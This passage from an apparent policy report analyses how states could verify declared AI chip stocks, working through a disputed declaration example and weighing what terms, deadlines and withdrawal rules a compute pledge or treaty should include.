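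Sales records offer a separate check. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an Epoch AI count that traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips to the companies that own them. They expect analysts could trace much of the remainder, leaving about a million chips unaccounted for. Smuggled chips are especially hard to count. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates that smugglers brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents (each equal to the computing power of one Nvidia H100 chip) into China through 2025. The median estimate, 660,000, would be about a third of China's total.

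The remaining error comes from undetected sites. *How to Catch a GPU* concludes that satellites reliably find data centers above about 10 megawatts, enough for roughly 10,000 H100s. A site a tenth that size uses the same kind of cooling equipment as a hospital or hotel, and 100 H100s fit in a 12-meter shipping container. If a state is actively hiding its chips, even a site with 10,000 to 100,000 of them might escape detection. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) likewise predicts that inspectors would know about the large clusters under an agreement, but that violators might keep small secret ones.

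### A disputed declaration

Suppose States A and B have made a political commitment to declare every AI chip of a standard type on their territory as of January 1 each year. State A declares 1.00 million. State B estimates that A has 1.20 million, with a 90 percent range of 0.95 to 1.45 million.

B should first check what the pledge says. It sets no limit, so A may own 1.20 million chips or 10 million, and only a false or incomplete declaration would break it. B should also compare the dates of the two figures. If A's stock grows by 10 percent a quarter, an honest January figure of 1.00 million would have become 1.10 million by April, when B's satellite images were taken, and that accounts for half the gap. Chips can also take weeks or months to go into service after delivery, so B may be counting deliveries while A counts working machines.

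B then has to check that both sides define a chip the same way. Nvidia's GB200 is a module containing two B200 processors, and Epoch AI finds that industry reports often confuse the module with the processor. If A owns 200,000 of these modules and counts each as one chip, while B counts both processors, the difference in definitions explains the entire gap.

A's figure is within B's range, but that does not clear A. If B's uncertainty follows a bell curve, B's evidence alone implies a 91 percent chance that A has more than 1.00 million chips. B therefore has good reason to ask questions, but this is a poor basis for an accusation, because even if A's declaration were exactly right, an estimate this imprecise would come out at 1.20 million or higher about 9 percent of the time. If B checked twenty honest declarations, it should expect about two gaps at least this large. American estimates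 of Soviet Backfire production in 1985 had the same weakness, because their error was larger than the difference in dispute.

At this stage B should ask A to explain and make no finding. If A answers promptly and specifically, B can drop the matter. If A refuses, B can fairly record an adherence concern, which requires only a suspicion. The refusal does not prove that the count was false, but *Verifying International Agreements on AI* points out that an agreement can make refusing to cooperate a breach in itself. If the pledge commits A to answer questions, A fails to adhere to that promise by staying silent, whatever the number of chips.

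Suppose A does answer, confirming that it counts every processor separately and listing its data centers as they stood on January 1. B combines this with new permits and images and narrows its range for that date to 1.15 to 1.35 million chips. Even the bottom of the range is 150,000 above the declaration. Assuming a bell curve as before, the chance that A had 1.00 million or fewer is about one in 50,000.

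B should not take that last number literally, because B's range reflects only the errors its analysts thought of. Epoch AI once misidentified the type of cooling equipment at a Microsoft data center in Wisconsin and calculated that the building used 1.5 gigawatts, far too much for its size. Before B accuses A, it should check that a second method with different assumptions, such as tracing sales, also gives a number well above 1.00 million.

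If it does, the gap exceeds the error and the result depends on A's explanation:

| A's explanation | Result |
|---|---|
| The extra chips are in warehouses, and the pledge covers only installed chips | No finding; B may propose a wider definition |
| The extra chips are in warehouses, and the pledge covers all chips on A's territory | Non-adherence, which A can correct |
| A has new ownership records, which B has not yet checked | Adherence concern until B checks them |
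| Companies hid the chips, and A promised only to report what it knew | No finding if A really did not know; A should correct the figure |
| Smugglers brought in the chips, and A promised a complete count | Non-adherence, though not deliberate |
| None | Non-adherence |

The same gap of 250,000 chips between A's declaration and B's new central estimate can therefore lead to any of the three results. Better satellites would not settle most of these cases, because the disagreement is about what A promised. B's finding would not bind other states. If B's new evidence is secret, a third state has good reason to treat the charge as only a concern, even if B is certain.

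### Responses under a pledge and under a treaty

The right to ask questions does not depend on the legal form. The consequences of the answers do:

| | Political pledge | Treaty in force |
|---|---|---|
| B's wide range | B asks questions. It may lawfully withhold its own declaration, but with little justification | B asks questions and must keep declaring its own chips |
| B's narrow range and no good explanation | B publishes a finding of non-adherence and may withhold data or leave at once | B publishes a finding of a violation, demands a correction, and may take countermeasures or suspend the treaty |
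| B turns out to be wrong | B loses credibility | B loses credibility, and any countermeasure it took was itself illegal |
| A wants to avoid further questions | A may leave the same day | A must follow the treaty's withdrawal clause, usually with months of notice |

In either case, B could also tighten its controls on exporting chips to A, which may hurt A more than any legal remedy. If a trade agreement between them forbade tighter controls, B could impose them only in response to a treaty breach.

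A treaty would give B somewhat stronger remedies, but it might make them too easy to use. Almost every provision of an agreement to exchange declarations is essential to its purpose, so even a slightly false declaration might be a material breach and give B grounds to suspend the whole treaty. The negotiators would need to define a margin of error that does not count as a breach.

The greatest advantage of a treaty in this case is that A cannot leave the agreement as soon as B asks about the missing chips. Under a pledge, A can leave lawfully and accuse B of harassment. B would then lose A's declaration, which was false but gave B a number to test.

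### Where chips differ from missiles

Companies own most AI chips, whereas governments owned the missiles and bombers that SALT II counted. Google, Microsoft, Amazon, Meta and Oracle are among the largest owners. Many developers rent their chips, and Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* notes that OpenAI and Anthropic do not own the vast majority of the chips they use. A government that promised a complete declaration would first need a law requiring companies to report their chips. The United States dropped its reporting requirement for large computing clusters in January 2025.

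Renting also makes it unclear which state should declare a chip. Suppose an American company owns 100,000 chips in a third country and rents them to a Chinese developer. The third country should declare them under a rule based on location, the United States under one based on ownership, and China under one based on use. If each government picked its own rule, all three might declare the same chips, or none might. Location is the best basis for the count, because inspectors can visit a site and each chip is in only one place. But a rule based on location would miss the computing power a state rents from abroad, so states should declare large foreign rentals separately. Those declarations would be the hardest to check. Developers rarely disclose the exact chips they have available, and Epoch AI calls many of its estimates of their computing power "substantially uncertain".

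Computing power also changes faster than any arsenal did. The Soviet Union had nearly the same number of missiles and bombers in 1990 as in 1979. According to Epoch AI, shipments of one family of AI chips, which Broadcom supplies to Google, doubled between the second and third quarters of 2026 to two million H100-equivalents. A yearly declaration would be badly out of date within months.

Chips also vary in computing power. Google's TPUv7 performs about 2.3 times as many operations a second as an H100, so a count of chips can miss most of a state's growth in compute. Converting the count to H100-equivalents helps, but it ignores memory and the speed of communication between chips, which also affect how well the chips run AI models. In November 2026 Epoch AI published an index that includes both. Two honest governments could rank the same two data centers differently because they used different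 measures.

In one respect, chips are easier to monitor than missiles. The Soviet Union built its missiles in its own factories, but the Taiwanese company TSMC makes most advanced AI chips. Only three companies make the high-bandwidth memory the chips need, and only the Dutch company ASML makes the most advanced lithography machines. If those companies' governments cooperated, monitors could count new chips before they reached either rival. They would still miss any chips that a state already had and never declared.

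### What to write into the pledge

A compute pledge needs a list as exact as the one that exposed the gaps in the Zapad-81 notice. It should specify the chip models covered, how to count modules, whether chips in storage count, the date of the count and the size of the smallest site to be declared. Exact rules take longer to negotiate and soon go out of date. Governments can also use them to work out how to stay just outside the limits. Russia appeared to do this in 2021, when it reported a huge exercise as several smaller ones. The owner of a large data center could likewise divide it into sites that are each too small to declare.

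A compute pledge should start with a baseline that both sides have examined, preferably with inspectors counting chips at a sample of sites. This would help avoid a dispute like the one over the SS-25, in which the two sides had no agreed figures for the older missile. But it would force the weaker state to reveal how far behind it is. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei's large data center in Inner Mongolia has 7 percent of the computing capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, and China may not want to confirm such comparisons. A state that hides chips at the start would also have to keep hiding them or admit that it lied. Letting states correct their first declaration without blame for, say, 90 days would help, though a state that cheated could wait to see what the other side had noticed.

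Unlike the Standing Consultative Commission, a named forum for compute questions should have deadlines, perhaps 30 days for a written answer and 60 for a meeting. Deadlines also put pressure on the accuser, who has to ask a question specific enough to answer. If B's estimate relied on an informer inside one of A's data centers, B would have to choose between asking a precise question and protecting its source, as the United States did over Soviet telemetry.

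The Reagan administration never defined the grades it used for its findings, but the participants in a compute pledge could agree on theirs in advance. For example, a party might report a concern only if its estimate is above the declared figure and the other party's answer is unsatisfactory. It might report non-adherence only if the declared figure is below the 90 percent ranges of two independent methods and no explanation consistent with the pledge's text accounts for the gap. Publishing the ranges would make findings easier to trust but would also help cheats. A could learn from B's first estimate that it might own 1.20 million chips, declare 1.00 million and stay within B's margin of error.

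The pledge should also state when one side's failure allows the other to stop declaring. The Vienna Document has no such rule, and the clause in the Iran deal set no limit on a participant's response. A compute pledge could adopt the limits that apply to countermeasures, such as withholding data only from the state at fault, and require the forum to meet first. But a state that wanted to leave could use the clause to look like the injured party. The clause would also do little to stop third states from passing the data to the state at fault.

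Finally, the pledge needs an end date and a rule for what happens afterwards, so that it does not lapse with only one side promising to continue, as New START did. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) proposes a five-year limit on the computing power used to train AI, with a possible two-year extension. A state could withdraw earlier in extraordinary circumstances with four months' notice, which is about how long the fastest construction of a leading AI data center has taken. Finke acknowledges that developers could use the last months of a fixed term to prepare for a race, and that lobbyists could target the expiry date.

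Those dangers are smaller for a declaration, which does not restrict what a state can do. A two-year term would suit the pace of change in chips, although frequent renewals would give each government more chances to demand unrelated concessions. The text should require declarations to continue while states negotiate a renewal, and should keep unanswered questions open after the pledge ends. The American findings on SALT II did not survive the end of that commitment. A state that remains answerable for its old declarations gains less by leaving during an inquiry, but it may also be more hesitant to join.
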